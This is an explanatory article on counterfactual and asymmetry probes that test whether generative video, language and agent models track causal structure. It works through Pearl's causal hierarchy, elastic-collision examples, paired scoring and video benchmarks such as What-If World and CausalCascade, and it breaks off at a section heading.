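# Counterfactual and asymmetry probes: testing whether generative models track causal structure

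## What it means for a model to track causal structure

Researchers use counterfactual and asymmetry probes to test whether a model that generates video, text or actions has learned the causal structure of its subject, meaning which variables directly affect which others, and how. A counterfactual probe changes one causal factor in the model's input, holds the rest fixed and compares the two outputs. An asymmetry probe swaps two things that are not causally interchangeable, such as a heavy and a light ball about to collide, and checks whether the model treats the two arrangements differently.

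*What-If World* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for video models that serve as simulators, describes a model that starts from one street scene and receives two instructions, to brake hard and to brake gently. The model generates two smooth, realistic decelerations, but the car covers the same distance in both. Each clip would pass if graded alone, and only comparing them reveals that the change of instruction had no effect on where the car stopped.

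A generative model learns a probability distribution. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) defines a language model as a distribution over strings of symbols. A video model has a distribution over clips, usually given a prompt or an opening frame, and an agent has one over actions, given what it has observed. Training moves this distribution closer to the data. A good fit means the model's outputs resemble situations as they arose in the data, including which features usually occur together. It does not settle what the model would produce if someone changed one of those features and left the others alone.

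### Seeing, doing and imagining

The vocabulary for this difference comes largely from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) sorts questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. A collection of video clips can illustrate all three. In each clip, a moving ball (the striker) hits a stationary ball (the target).

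An association is what one observation implies about another, such as how often the target leaves fast among clips with a heavy striker. This is written P(fast exit | heavy) and can be found by counting clips. An intervention sets a variable from outside. Pearl writes P(fast exit | do(heavy)) for how often the target would leave fast if an experimenter put a heavy striker into every collision, regardless of which ball would otherwise have been there. The "do" marks a value that someone imposed. A counterfactual concerns a case that has already happened. For example, if the striker in a particular clip was light and the target moved away slowly, the counterfactual question is whether the target would have left fast had the striker been heavy.

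A structural causal model makes all three precise. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it by four ingredients: the observed variables, a set of background variables that the model leaves unexplained, one function for each observed variable, and a probability distribution over the background. Each function computes its variable from that variable's direct causes and some of the background. For the collisions the functions might be:

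- speed ← f(U₁)
- mass ← g(speed, U₂)
- exit ← h(mass, speed, U₃)

The U terms stand for everything else, such as bumps in the table or the exact point of contact. To get an association, we run the functions as they are and count the outcomes. To get the effect of do(heavy), we replace the function for mass with the value "heavy", leave the other two functions unchanged, and count again. To get a counterfactual, we first infer the values of the U terms from what actually happened, then make the replacement and run the functions forward with those inferred values. *Filtered-CoPhy*, a benchmark of simulated physics discussed below, applies this procedure to pairs of trajectories.

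The functions also have a direction, which associations lack. Mud and rain are evidence of each other, but making mud with a garden hose does not cause rain. P(rain | mud) is therefore higher than P(rain), while P(rain | do(mud)) equals P(rain). Pearl notes that until a few decades ago, scientists had no equation for the obvious fact that mud does not cause rain. Asymmetry probes test for this one-way dependence.

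### A worked example

Suppose half of the strikers in the footage are heavy. The crew set the launcher's speed first, and tended to load heavy balls when it was low. As a result, 80% of heavy strikers move slowly, but only 20% of light ones do.

| Striker | Share of all clips | Probability that the target exits fast |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy, fast | 10% | 0.9 |
| Heavy, slow | 40% | 0.5 |
| Light, fast | 40% | 0.4 |
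| Light, slow | 10% | 0.1 |

Someone who only watches the footage will find these frequencies:

- P(fast exit | heavy) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58
- P(fast exit | light) = 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34

Now let an experimenter choose the mass without touching the launcher. Over the whole collection half of the launches are fast and half are slow, and that split now applies to heavy and light strikers alike:

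- P(fast exit | do(heavy)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70
- P(fast exit | do(light)) = 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25

This second calculation follows Pearl's adjustment formula, P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, z) P(z), which averages over the third variable z (here, speed), weighted by its overall frequencies. The true effect of mass is a difference of 0.45. The difference in the footage is 0.24, because heavy strikers mostly arrive slowly, which offsets part of the effect of their mass.

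A video model that copies the footage perfectly will reproduce the smaller figure. Given a prompt that mentions only a heavy ball, it generates a slow approach four times out of five, as the crew did, and so understates the effect of mass by almost half. If the prompt or the opening frame also fixes the speed, the same model produces the correct differences of 0.5 for fast launches and 0.4 for slow ones, which average to 0.45. A test of mass therefore has to hold speed constant, and its designer has to know to do this.

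The footage cannot supply that knowledge. The figures 0.70 and 0.25 are correct if speed influences the choice of mass, or if some further factor influences both. But suppose one spring launches every ball with the same push, so that a heavy ball is slow because it is heavy. Then changing the mass also changes the speed, and the full effect of the change is the difference between 0.58 and 0.34. The clips would be the same in either case. Pearl notes that when every pair of variables has a direct link, as in this example, the data can neither confirm nor refute the assumed arrows.

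An intervention can have the opposite effect from the one observational data suggest. Bareinboim and colleagues construct a population in which a drug helps people with a natural resistance to a disease and harms everyone else. Physicians prescribe it mainly for a symptom that only resistant people have. Among people who take the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. But if everyone took it, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody did.

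Their Causal Hierarchy Theorem generalises the point. For almost every structural causal model, there are other models that agree with it on all associations but disagree on interventions, and others that agree on all interventions but disagree on counterfactuals. In one of their examples, treatment and recovery are independent coin flips in the data. The data are consistent with a useless drug, but also with one that would raise the recovery rate from one half to three quarters if everybody received it, provided that the patients it would cure normally never receive it.

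Pearl concluded in 2018 that machine learning systems that only optimise some property of the observed data are confined to association, whatever their objective function. The force of this argument depends on what the data contain. Kim (2026) writes in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* that prediction of passively observed events does not determine what would happen under other actions "without additional assumptions or interventions". Records of a robot's own actions can supply the interventions. In *WhatIf*, which presents a model for robotic manipulation, Yang, Sun and Zhao (2026) derive conditions under which the observed and the interventional predictions coincide. The main ones are that nothing outside the recorded history influenced both the choice of action and its result, and that the records include each action of interest in each relevant situation.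 Ordinary video is not guaranteed to meet these conditions. Text is a mixed case because some of it reports experiments.

### Counterfactuals in the strict sense

Most tests called "counterfactual" compare two interventions. The braking clips are a typical example. The model generates one video for each instruction, and the opening frame doesn't show the road's grip or the car's weight, so these could differ between the two videos. A strict counterfactual keeps all such unobserved circumstances as they were in the original case.

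The collision example shows how much extra information this takes. Out of 100 collisions with a fast, light striker, the target leaves slowly in 60. With a heavy striker at the same speed, it would leave slowly in only 10. If those 10 are all among the original 60, the heavier ball would have changed the result in 50 of the 60 cases, or 83%. If none of them are, it would have changed the result in all 60, but it would also have made the target leave slowly in 10 collisions where it did not with a light ball. Both possibilities fit the same experimental frequencies. Yang and colleagues raise the same difficulty for robots. A perfect model of what follows each action determines the average gain from switching actions, but not how often the switch would do harm.

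Simulators avoid this problem because a programmer can run the same collision twice. *CoPhy* (Baradel, Neverova and colleagues, 2019) uses a simulator to test models. A model sees a six-second sequence, such as a tower of blocks falling over. It then receives an altered first frame, with one block moved or removed, and has to predict where everything ends up. The masses, friction and gravity stay the same, but a still frame doesn't show them, so the model has to infer them from the first sequence. *Filtered-CoPhy* (2022) extends this work to predictions made directly in pixels and removes starting situations in which the hidden quantities make no significant difference to the outcome.

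In language models, the unobserved circumstance is the randomness of sampling, because the model picks each word by a weighted random draw. Editing a prompt and generating again uses fresh draws, so the new text has no particular connection to the old one. Ravfogel and colleagues restore the connection by rewriting the draw so that each candidate word gets its score plus a random number, and the word with the highest total is chosen. They infer random numbers that are consistent with the original text and reuse them after the change. The result still depends on an assumption about how the draw is written, because other ways of writing it would give the same results for every intervention but different counterfactuals.

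The looser comparison is enough for many purposes. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, point out that counterfactual results, averaged over all individuals, should equal the interventional result. Two sets of generated clips can therefore show whether a model has the average effect of mass right, but not whether it would have got one particular collision right.

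### World models and unfamiliar conditions

Between its input and output, a neural network computes long lists of numbers called hidden states (often also called latent states). A world model, in the broad sense that suits most of this research, is whatever inside a model represents how its environment changes and responds to actions.

Narrower definitions of a world model differ. The survey *World Models* (2026) finds no universally accepted definition and lists uses of the term that range from learned simulators for planning to video generators with no explicit notion of action. Kim requires a state that summarises more than the current observation, change in that state over time, and a response to action. *WorldFoundry* (2026) requires that futures under alternative interventions branch from a shared state, with the consequences of each intervention constraining what comes next. The braking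 model would fail that last requirement. None of these definitions requires a model to be complete. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) gives the example of a mathematical model of the atmosphere, which captures the aspects that matter for weather forecasting.

An input is out-of-distribution when it is unlike the model's training data. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, treat many such shifts as interventions on the process that generates the data, such as moving the objects in an image or changing the starting conditions of an environment. Other shifts, such as a bias in which cases get into the sample, don't fit this description. Suppose a second film crew loads its balls at random. The physics is unchanged, so a model that has learned how exits depend on mass and speed together needs no correction, but a model that has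 learned only that heavy strikers produce fast exits 58% of the time will be wrong, because the rate is now 70%. This is why we can hope that causal probes will help predict how a model behaves in new conditions.

### Two readings of the same success

Researchers disagree about what the success of generative models implies. Some think that a network trained to predict enough varied data learns mechanisms, because those mechanisms produced the data. Others think it learns surface regularities that usually agree with the mechanisms. According to Yang and colleagues, the second could happen because the training objective rewards correct prediction of the next state, which a network can achieve by linking a visual arrangement to its most frequent successor without learning which object caused which change.

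The evidence on whether generative models track causal structure is mixed. In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) review work on networks that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Other researchers could read the position of the pieces from the networks' hidden states, and could edit those states to steer the predicted moves towards ones that suited the edited board. Brodjian and colleagues also cite a finding that video generators predict physical motion accurately within the range of their training data and poorly beyond it. They add a warning from their own experiments, in which every network's state was easy to read but not all were easy to edit.

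Richens and Everitt ask whether an agent must learn a causal model to adapt to new domains, or whether other inductive biases (the built-in leanings of a network and its training method) are sufficient. They prove that a causal model is necessary for agents that adapt well enough to a large enough set of shifts. Whether a given network is such an agent has to be tested, and ordinary test data are a poor guide. A network that has learned causal structure and one that has learned only associations would both predict that heavier strikers send targets off faster and that harder braking usually comes with shorter stops. Their predictions differ only when someone separates factors that occurred together in the training data. The answer may also vary by variable. A video model could represent the mechanism of force correctly but have only a stock association for friction, in which case success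 with one would be weak evidence about the other.

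## How a probe is built and scored

A head-on collision between two balls is enough to build a complete probe, because simple formulas give the right outcome for any pair of masses. The striker has mass m₁ and velocity u, and the target has mass m₂ and starts at rest. In an elastic collision, the total momentum and the total kinetic energy are the same before and after. Physics LibreTexts' *Totally Elastic Collisions* derives the final velocities from these two conditions. For a target at rest they are:

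- striker: v₁ = u × (m₁ − m₂) / (m₁ + m₂)
- target: v₂ = u × 2m₁ / (m₁ + m₂)

A negative v₁ means that the striker bounces back.

### Three kinds of pair

Suppose a 1 kg striker moves right at 2 m/s and hits a 3 kg target. The striker rebounds at 1 m/s, and the target leaves at 1 m/s. If we swap the masses and keep the striker's initial speed the same, the 3 kg striker continues right at 1 m/s and the 1 kg target leaves at 3 m/s. These two scenes are an expected-change pair, meaning two inputs whose correct outcomes differ. Swapping the masses makes this an asymmetry probe. A counterfactual probe would change only one mass. For example, if only the striker's mass changes, from 1 kg to 3 kg, the striker stops and the target leaves at 2 m/s.

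Doubling both masses gives an expected-no-change pair. The velocities depend only on the ratio of the masses, so a 2 kg striker and a 6 kg target move as the 1 kg and 3 kg balls did. Repainting the balls wouldn't change the outcome either, but doubling the masses is a harder test. A model that has learned only that heavier strikers send targets off faster will pass when the masses are exchanged, but will wrongly speed up the target when they are doubled.

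In a mirrored pair, the second striker comes from the right instead of the left, and every velocity changes sign. This catches models that associate an outcome with one side of the picture.

The table shows how well five rules predict whether the striker moves left or right after the collision. Each figure is the share of pairs in which a rule gets both scenes right. The last two columns start from both original scenes.

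| Rule | Masses exchanged | Masses doubled | Scene mirrored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "left" | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Flip a coin | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Strikers under 2 kg bounce back | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Strikers lighter than the target go left, heavier ones go right | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Strikers lighter than the target bounce back | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Three of the rules pass the exchange, but only the last is correct.

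### Scoring pairs

If each scene counts separately, a model that always answers "left" gets 50% on pairs of scenes with the masses exchanged, the same as a model that guesses at random. A paired score gives credit only when both answers are right. Because the correct answers are opposite, always answering "left" gets 0%, while random guessing gets ½ × ½ = 25%. A paired score well below 25% therefore suggests that a model is ignoring the change rather than guessing.

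A scorer that measures speeds also needs to check the difference between the two outputs. Suppose the target should leave at 1 m/s in one scene and 3 m/s in the other. If the scorer accepts errors of up to 1 m/s, a model that generates 2 m/s both times will pass both scenes.

Paired scoring has a longer history in tests of language models. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) defines a contrast set as a group of slightly edited inputs, and counts a model as consistent only if it is right on all of them. *A Shortcut-Aware Video-QA Benchmark for Physical Understanding via Minimal Video Pairs* (Krojer, Komeili and colleagues, 2025) applies the same rule to pairs of similar videos that have the same question but opposite answers. People scored 92.9%, the best open-source model scored 40.2%, and guessing would score 25%.

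*PhysResponse* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models by having them continue simulated scenes in which a small change, for example in speed, decides whether one object tips another over. One of the models, the video generator PhysRVG, produced clips in which objects hardly moved. It scored 50% on single scenes near the tipping point, where both outcomes counted equally, and 0% on pairs, which is almost exactly how a model that always gives the same answer would score.

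Single-item accuracy limits what a paired score can be. Johnson and Marasović (2023) worked out the range in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* A model that gets half the items right can have a paired score anywhere from 0% to 50%, and one that gets three quarters right must score between 50% and 75%. If the errors fall at random, the paired score is roughly the square of the accuracy. They compare a model with 65% accuracy and a paired score of 45% with another that has 75% and 55%. Random errors would give paired scores of about 42% and 56%, so the first model gets complete pairs right more often than its accuracy implies and the second slightly less often, even though the second scores higher on both measures. The random-error estimate assumes that all items are equally hard, which is rarely true.

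The chance rate also depends on how a model guesses. In *Vinoground* (2024), a model has to match two captions with two videos, and its strictest score requires four correct choices. A model that guessed randomly and independently each time would get all four right 1 time in 16. *Vinoground* sets the chance rate at 1 in 6, which is correct for a model that gives each combination of caption and video a random score and always picks the higher-scoring combination.

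### How a probe can mislead

A model can't respond to a change that its input doesn't contain. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future*, edit simulated scenes by deleting, moving or resizing an object, or by changing its mass. The first three edits alter the opening frame, but changing the mass does not, so unless the prompt mentions the mass, the model receives the same input for both versions of the scene. A still frame doesn't show speed either, which is why *The Latent Clock* (2026) restricts one of its tests of video generators to balls that fall from rest. Probe designers can fix this by stating the hidden value in the prompt or supplying a few frames of motion, then checking that a person could recover the value from the input.

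The opposite mistake is to tell the model too much. Given the prompt "the light ball bounces back off the heavy one", a model can illustrate the outcome without having to work it out. Cai and colleagues therefore leave the consequence out of both prompts. Li, Zhang and colleagues used some prompts that describe outcomes, and with those the best model got 42.1% of the decidable pairs right. With prompts that omitted the tested outcomes, no model got more than 12.0% right, although the wording also differed in other ways.

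A model can sometimes answer a question from its wording alone. *STRAND* (2026), a benchmark of yes/no questions about videos, tests a language model on the questions without the videos. The model scored 52.6% on one of the benchmark's measures, and 59.8% when it was also given a detailed caption. These scores are better baselines than 50%. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026) combines several such checks, including blanking the video, removing the question and shuffling the options, because each controls for only some possible shortcuts.

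An edit can also make the input more unusual. A prompt about a 3 kg table-tennis ball changes the mass, but it also describes something that hardly ever appears in training data. If the video gets worse, either the mass or the unfamiliarity might be the cause. One control is to use balls that look alike, so that neither arrangement is more familiar. Another is to add an equally unusual but causally irrelevant edit and check whether it degrades the video as much. Even ordinary irrelevant edits can degrade the output. Begiristain, Dünkel and Kortylewski (2026) found in *CRONOS* that, for two video models, recolouring an object changed the quality of the result at least as much as regenerating the clip.

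That comparison also addresses random variation. A video generator usually starts from random noise, set by a number called the seed, so two clips from one prompt will differ. Suppose the target's exit speed varies between 0.8 and 3.2 m/s across seeds. If a single pair then has speeds of 1 and 3 m/s, the seed alone could explain the difference. Li, Zhang and colleagues use the same seed for both members of a pair. This removes one source of difference, but changing the prompt can still alter unrelated parts of the clip, so the test also needs several seeds. Begiristain and colleagues divide the average difference between edited versions by the average difference between seeds. A result above 1 means that the edit has a larger effect than chance variation. They apply this to clip quality, but a tester could do the same with exit speeds.

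Sometimes the input allows several correct outcomes. The formulas above assume that the balls lose no energy, which a photograph can't show. Sanborn (2014), in *Testing Bayesian and heuristic predictions of mass judgments of colliding objects*, gives a more general version with a bounciness e, which runs from 0 for wet clay to 1 for something close to billiard balls:

- striker: v₁ = u × (m₁ − e·m₂) / (m₁ + m₂)
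- target: v₂ = u × m₁(1 + e) / (m₁ + m₂)

The 1 kg striker bounces back from the 3 kg target only if the coefficient of restitution, e, is greater than one third. A clip that shows the striker creeping forward may therefore be correct for less bouncy balls. The target's speed is a safer test. It lies between 0.5 and 1 m/s when the striker is the light ball, and between 1.5 and 3 m/s when the striker is the heavy one. These ranges don't overlap, so the target should leave faster when the balls are swapped, even if e differs between the two clips. Where no such measure exists, the tester can accept a range of outcomes. Begiristain and colleagues simulate each event with three sets of physical parameters and compare the generated clip with the closest match.

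Finally, the model may be unable to produce the event. Li, Xu and colleagues looked for the first error in each of 90 generated chain reactions. In 84.4% of them, the scene became inconsistent or an expected event failed to happen before anyone could judge what caused what. A clip can also contain the right objects without the right physics. *GAUGE* (2026) measures momentum transfer in generated Newton's cradles (rows of hanging balls that knock into one another), and many recognisable cradles fail to reproduce the repeated collisions. A tester should therefore first check that the model can render an ordinary collision, and report undecidable pairs separately. For instance, the best model in *PhysResponse* got 42.1% of decidable pairs right but 34.6% of all pairs.

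The measuring tools also need to be checked. When Li, Zhang and colleagues ran physically correct videos through their pipeline, it recovered gravity, friction and speed with errors of 1.1% to 3.6%. It was less reliable on events, where it matched human annotators 79% of the time. If these errors were independent, the pipeline would match the annotators on both members of a pair only about 62% of the time.

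### What follows from a pass or a fail

If a model passes the exchange with these controls in place, its output depends on the masses in that scene, and in the right direction, but the model may not compute anything like the formulas.

Psychologists have faced the same problem when studying people. In the experiments that Sanborn discusses, participants watch two blocks collide and judge which is heavier. Two shortcuts explain much of their behaviour: the block that moves faster afterwards is lighter, and a block that bounces back is lighter. A model that combines Newtonian mechanics with uncertain perception also explains much of it. Sanborn tested the two accounts against each other by hiding one block after contact. Neither shortcut applies when the striker is hidden, so people who relied only on them would have to guess, but participants were right 62% of the time in one version of the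 experiment and 68% in another. This favoured the Newtonian account over those shortcuts, but a simple weighted sum of the visible speeds also reproduced the main results.

The 1 kg and 3 kg balls would not expose the shortcuts. When the light ball strikes, both balls leave at 1 m/s, and the rebound correctly indicates which ball is heavier. When the heavy ball strikes, the lighter target leaves faster. A 4 kg striker and a 5 kg target make a better test. If the striker arrives at 2 m/s, it rebounds at about 0.2 m/s and the target leaves at about 1.8 m/s, so the faster ball is the heavier one.

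A fail is informative only if the model could detect the change and can render the event. It then shows that the model did not use the masses correctly in that scene and with that prompt, though the information might still exist in its hidden states. Two identical clips suggest that the model ignored the change, whereas a difference in the wrong direction suggests a misleading association from the training data. If doubling both masses alters the motion, the model is responding to something that should not affect it.

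A range of values gives stronger evidence than one pair. *SCENARIO* (2026), which presents a video generator with physical controls, includes simulated scenes with an object's mass set to 0.25, 0.5, 2 and 4 times its starting value. Applied to the striker in a collision between balls that start out equal, with a launch speed of 2 m/s, these values give the following results:

| Striker's mass relative to the target | Striker afterwards (m/s) | Target afterwards (m/s) | Target, if its speed were proportional to the striker's mass (m/s) |
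|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −1.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | −0.67 | 1.33 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 2.67 | 4 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 3.2 | 8 |

A model that produces random speeds will put two of them in the right order half the time, but all five only once in 120 attempts on average. Checking the shape of the curve tests more than checking the order. The proportional rule in the last column gets every comparison between two masses in the right order, but it puts no limit on the target's speed, which can never exceed twice the striker's original speed. The rule also doesn't predict the striker's motion after the collision, which should switch direction at the point where the masses are equal.

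Many positive results lack this kind of support. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026) reports that a model's predictions differ for heavy and light objects, but cautions that the test used few scenes and one seed, and did not vary the mass ratio step by step.

*PhysResponse* shows how much a graded test and a test of outcomes can disagree. Li, Zhang and colleagues estimated the gravity in each generated clip by replaying the scene in a simulator with different values and choosing the one that best matched the motion. This works only if the other quantities stay fixed. A sliding block slows at a rate equal to friction times gravity, so halving one and doubling the other gives the same clip. Similarly, a collision reveals only the ratio of two masses. Of 2,385 results with both measurements, 929 had the right outcome but a large error in gravity. Across the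 ten models, the rank correlation between the gravity in the prompt and the gravity in the clip lay between −0.13 and +0.16. It was +0.77 for physically correct videos, so the measurement was imperfect but could have detected a strong response.

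## Pairs of generated videos: changing a mass, a force or a viewpoint

Most physics tests for video generators grade one clip at a time. A well-known example is Physics-IQ, from *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2026). A model continues footage of a real physical experiment, and a program compares where and when things move in the generated and real clips. A high score shows that the model predicted that experiment well, but it doesn't show what the model would have generated if one of the objects had been heavier. Begiristain and colleagues point out that a low score can also be unfair if the generated clip shows another possible outcome.

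Testing how a model responds to a change requires comparing its results with and without that change. VACT, a system from 2025, combined causal analysis with a language model to automate tests of causal behaviour in generated videos, without human annotation. In 2026, three benchmarks focused on particular kinds of change. *What-If World* edits a phrase in the prompt, CausalCascade edits an object in a simulated chain reaction, and *CRONOS* edits the camera position, the colours, the object or the surroundings.

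### Changing one phrase in a prompt

Cai and colleagues wrote 319 pairs of prompts for *What-If World*. The opening frames come from two collections of real footage, nuScenes for driving and DROID for robot arms. Two specialists, one from each field, watched 1,000 clips and listed 32 variables that could change what happened next. They kept the variables that mattered in both fields and that they could vary in isolation, then sorted them into six groups: friction, material or medium, obstacles, position, force and timing.

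Each frame shows the moment just before the action starts. The two prompts describe the camera and the scene identically and differ only in one phrase, such as "a gentle, slow-speed crawl forward" and "a maximum-effort rapid launch forward". When a real frame contradicted a prompt, for example by showing a sunny road that was supposed to be icy, the team altered the frame with an image editor, so in those pairs the input image differs as well as the prompt.

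Nine models, five of them closed, generated one clip for each prompt. An automated judge, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, then answered yes/no questions about four things:

- **Adherence:** whether each video shows the prompted action, and whether the two actions differ as the prompts do.
- **Physics:** whether each video obeys basic physical constraints, and whether the two videos match until the change takes effect and then diverge plausibly.
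- **Environment:** whether the background stays stable within each video, and whether it matches across the pair.
- **Outcome:** whether the two videos end in different states, with the difference in the right direction. This applies only to pairs.

In a sample of 421 cases, the judge agreed with human annotators on 82.3% of decisions. The annotators agreed with each other on 84.0%.

The benchmark's main score is the average of the four pass rates for pairs. Grok Imagine came first with 51.7%, followed by Veo 3.1 with 50.9% and Seedance 2.0 with 41.8%. The main score is more lenient than a strict paired score, because a model can earn partial credit on a pair while ignoring the change. Two identical clips with a steady background pass the environment check and fail the other three, which gives 25%. HunyuanVideo-1.5 got this result on 30 pairs about overtaking, with 100% for environment and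 0% for the other checks. The four open models averaged 27.8%, only slightly more than the 25% for ignoring every change.

The outcome score on its own is more informative. It was 45.1% for Grok Imagine, 44.8% for Veo 3.1 and 10.7% for HunyuanVideo-1.5. Over all nine models, about 712 of the 2,871 pairs had the right outcome. The judge found that the difference went the wrong way in about 212 others. In one example, a car meant to brake behind a taxi ended up closer to it. Random variation between clips alone should make both directions about equally common, so the models do respond to some of these changes.

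The models respond to some variables far more than others. They got the outcomes right in 40.4% of pairs for force, 30.9% for position, 23.9% for material or medium, 15.5% for obstacles, 15.3% for timing and 14.2% for friction. Within these groups, the easiest category was gentle versus hard acceleration (75.4%) and the hardest was object mass (7.4%). The models succeeded on mass in 10 of 135 attempts. Grok Imagine and Veo 3.1 produced eight of those successes, and five of the nine models had none.

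Cai and colleagues suggest that models respond to what is visually prominent. Hard acceleration produces a dramatic change on screen, whereas a light cup and a heavy block can look the same in the opening frame. But the categories also differ in how much a model has to infer. Telling a model that a car accelerates harder almost tells it that the car gets further. To show a car braking on ice, a model has to combine the action with a property of the road. The altered frames help to separate these explanations because they show the ice clearly. In one such pair, the model drew the snow correctly, yet the car stopped in about the same distance as on the dry road, so a lack of visual cues doesn't explain that failure.

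The timing pairs include an asymmetry probe. A robot gripper either descends onto a marker pen and then closes, or closes in mid-air and then descends. Closing first should leave the pen on the table. In a typical failure, the gripper picks up the pen in both cases.

### Failures that single videos hide

Cai and colleagues emphasize the gap between single-video and paired scores. The gap is largest for HunyuanVideo-1.5, which passed the physics check on 64.4% of single videos but only 12.2% of pairs. By the random-error estimate described earlier, both videos would pass in about 41% of pairs (0.644²), still far above the actual score. For Grok Imagine, the same calculation gives 50% and the actual paired score was 42.6%, so random error would account for most of its gap.

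Squaring is only appropriate if a pair passes exactly when both of its videos do, which isn't true of these checks. On environment, eight of the nine models scored higher on pairs than on single videos, which would otherwise be impossible. The paired physics check also depends on whether the action took place, which the single-video check doesn't cover. A car driving at a steady speed obeys the laws of physics even if the prompt was for a braking car.

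HunyuanVideo-1.5 showed the prompted action in only 42.6% of its videos. If adherence and physics were independent, both would be right in both videos of a pair (0.426 × 0.644)², or 7.5%, of the time. The model's paired physics score is higher, at 12.2%. Its large gap is therefore what one would expect from a generator that often fails to follow its prompt, a failure that a viewer can see in a single video.

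Across all nine models, only 314 of the 2,871 pairs passed every single-video check. Of these, about 41 (13.1%) failed on paired physics and about 26 (8.3%) had the wrong outcome. In the whole benchmark, 2,194 pairs failed on paired physics and 2,159 on outcome, so only about 2% of the physics failures and 1% of the outcome failures were in pairs that passed every single-video check. When a pair failed at least one of those checks, its outcome was wrong 83% of the time.

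The paired test still adds information. A clip may fail a single-video check for an unrelated reason, such as a building warping in the background. A tester would then know the clip was faulty, but not that braking harder had made no difference to where the car stopped. Paired scores also change the ranking of the models. Seedance 2.0 had the best single-video average, at 69.5%, but came third on pairs.

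The 8.3% figure could also be too low or too high. The judge was given both videos and both prompts when it answered the single-video questions. The similarity between two clips could have led it to mark one as not following its prompt, a failure that someone grading each clip separately might have missed. That would make the hidden share look smaller than it is. But the judge disagreed with human annotators on 17.7% of decisions, so a good part of the 26 hidden outcome failures could be its own errors.

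Most failures in this benchmark are visible in a single video because the models so often skip the action or distort the scene. As models make fewer of these mistakes, the share of failures that show up only when the paired videos are compared should grow.

### Changing one object in a chain reaction

*What-If World* has no correct video to compare with, so its results depend entirely on the judge. In *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future*, Li, Xu and colleagues present CausalCascade, which has a simulated answer for both members of each pair. Its 50 scenes contain domino rows, seesaws, unstable structures and Galton boards (upright boards with pegs that a ball bounces off as it falls). One event sets off the next. For example, a ball might tip a seesaw, releasing another ball that knocks over a row of dominoes.

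The team changed one object at a time and ran the simulation again. After screening, they kept 2,832 variants: 326 with an object deleted, 747 with an object moved, 290 with an object's size changed and 1,469 with an object's mass changed. They tested nine open models on 225 variants with clearly visible consequences. Each model received the opening frame and a prompt that described the objects and gave their masses in kilograms, but did not mention any future event, so a change of mass appeared only as a different number in the prompt. The team used the same random seed for both videos in a pair.

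The scoring measures which parts of the picture move. For each video, a program marks every pixel where something moves at any time. Let F be the set of marked pixels in the original simulation and C the set in the altered one. Three regions follow from these:

- P, the pixels in both F and C, where motion should be preserved
- S, the pixels only in F, where the change suppresses motion
- A, the pixels only in C, where the change adds motion

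The program finds the same regions in the two generated videos (P′, S′ and A′) and compares them:

- Effect = (|S ∩ S′| + |A ∩ A′|) / (|S ∪ S′| + |A ∪ A′|)
- Preserve = |P ∩ P′| / |P ∪ P′|

The vertical bars denote the number of pixels. Effect is high if motion appears and disappears where it should, and Preserve is high if the unaffected motion stays in place. Both run from 0 to 1. Both are needed because a model could score high on Preserve by changing nothing, or on Effect by changing everything.

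Suppose a row of dominoes covers 100 pixels when it falls. Someone moves the middle domino out of line, and the simulated row now stops halfway, after 50 pixels. Five possible generated pairs would score as follows:

| Generated pair | Effect | Preserve |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both videos | 1 | 1 |
| Whole row falls both times | 0 | 0.5 |
| Right response, but the row is displaced by half its width | 0.33 | 0.33 |
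| Right response, but the row is displaced by its full width | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing moves | 0 | 0 |

A model that ignores the gap can thus score better than one that responds correctly in slightly the wrong place. That matters for the interpretation of the results, which were very low for every kind of change:

| Change | Effect, average of nine models | Effect, best model | Preserve, average of nine models | Preserve, best model |
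|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object deleted | 0.034 | 0.045 | 0.161 | 0.251 |
| Object moved | 0.036 | 0.053 | 0.161 | 0.288 |
| Size changed | 0.033 | 0.055 | 0.168 | 0.304 |
| Mass changed | 0.028 | 0.036 | 0.163 | 0.268 |

Li, Xu and colleagues conclude that the models neither produce the consequences of a change nor limit their response to the right parts of the scene. The scores are consistent with that, but a model that understood the change and put the motion in the wrong place would also score low. In the unaltered scenes, the overlap between generated and simulated motion averaged 0.194, and the best model reached 0.312. When two videos both put their motion largely in the wrong place, the difference between them will be in the wrong place too. A baseline would help, such as the score of a second simulation with slightly different starting positions. Even that simulation might score badly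 on a Galton board, where a tiny deviation can send the ball to the other side of a peg.

The low ceiling may also explain why mass did only a little worse than the visible changes. In *What-If World*, the easiest category was about ten times as successful as mass, whereas here deleting an object raised the average Effect from 0.028 to 0.034.

Some individual pairs are clearer than the averages. In one scene, a row of dominoes leads to a fork, and moving a critical domino leaves a gap that stops the simulated chain before it gets there. Wan2.2-I2V-A14B, the model with the best motion scores, generated a chain that mostly continued down both branches in either case, even though the gap was visible in the opening frame of the altered version. In another scene, changing a barrel's mass changed where it settled in the simulation, but the generated barrel rocked back and forth in nearly the same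 way both times. The team chose these examples as illustrations, so they don't show how common such cases are.

### Missing knowledge or failed rendering

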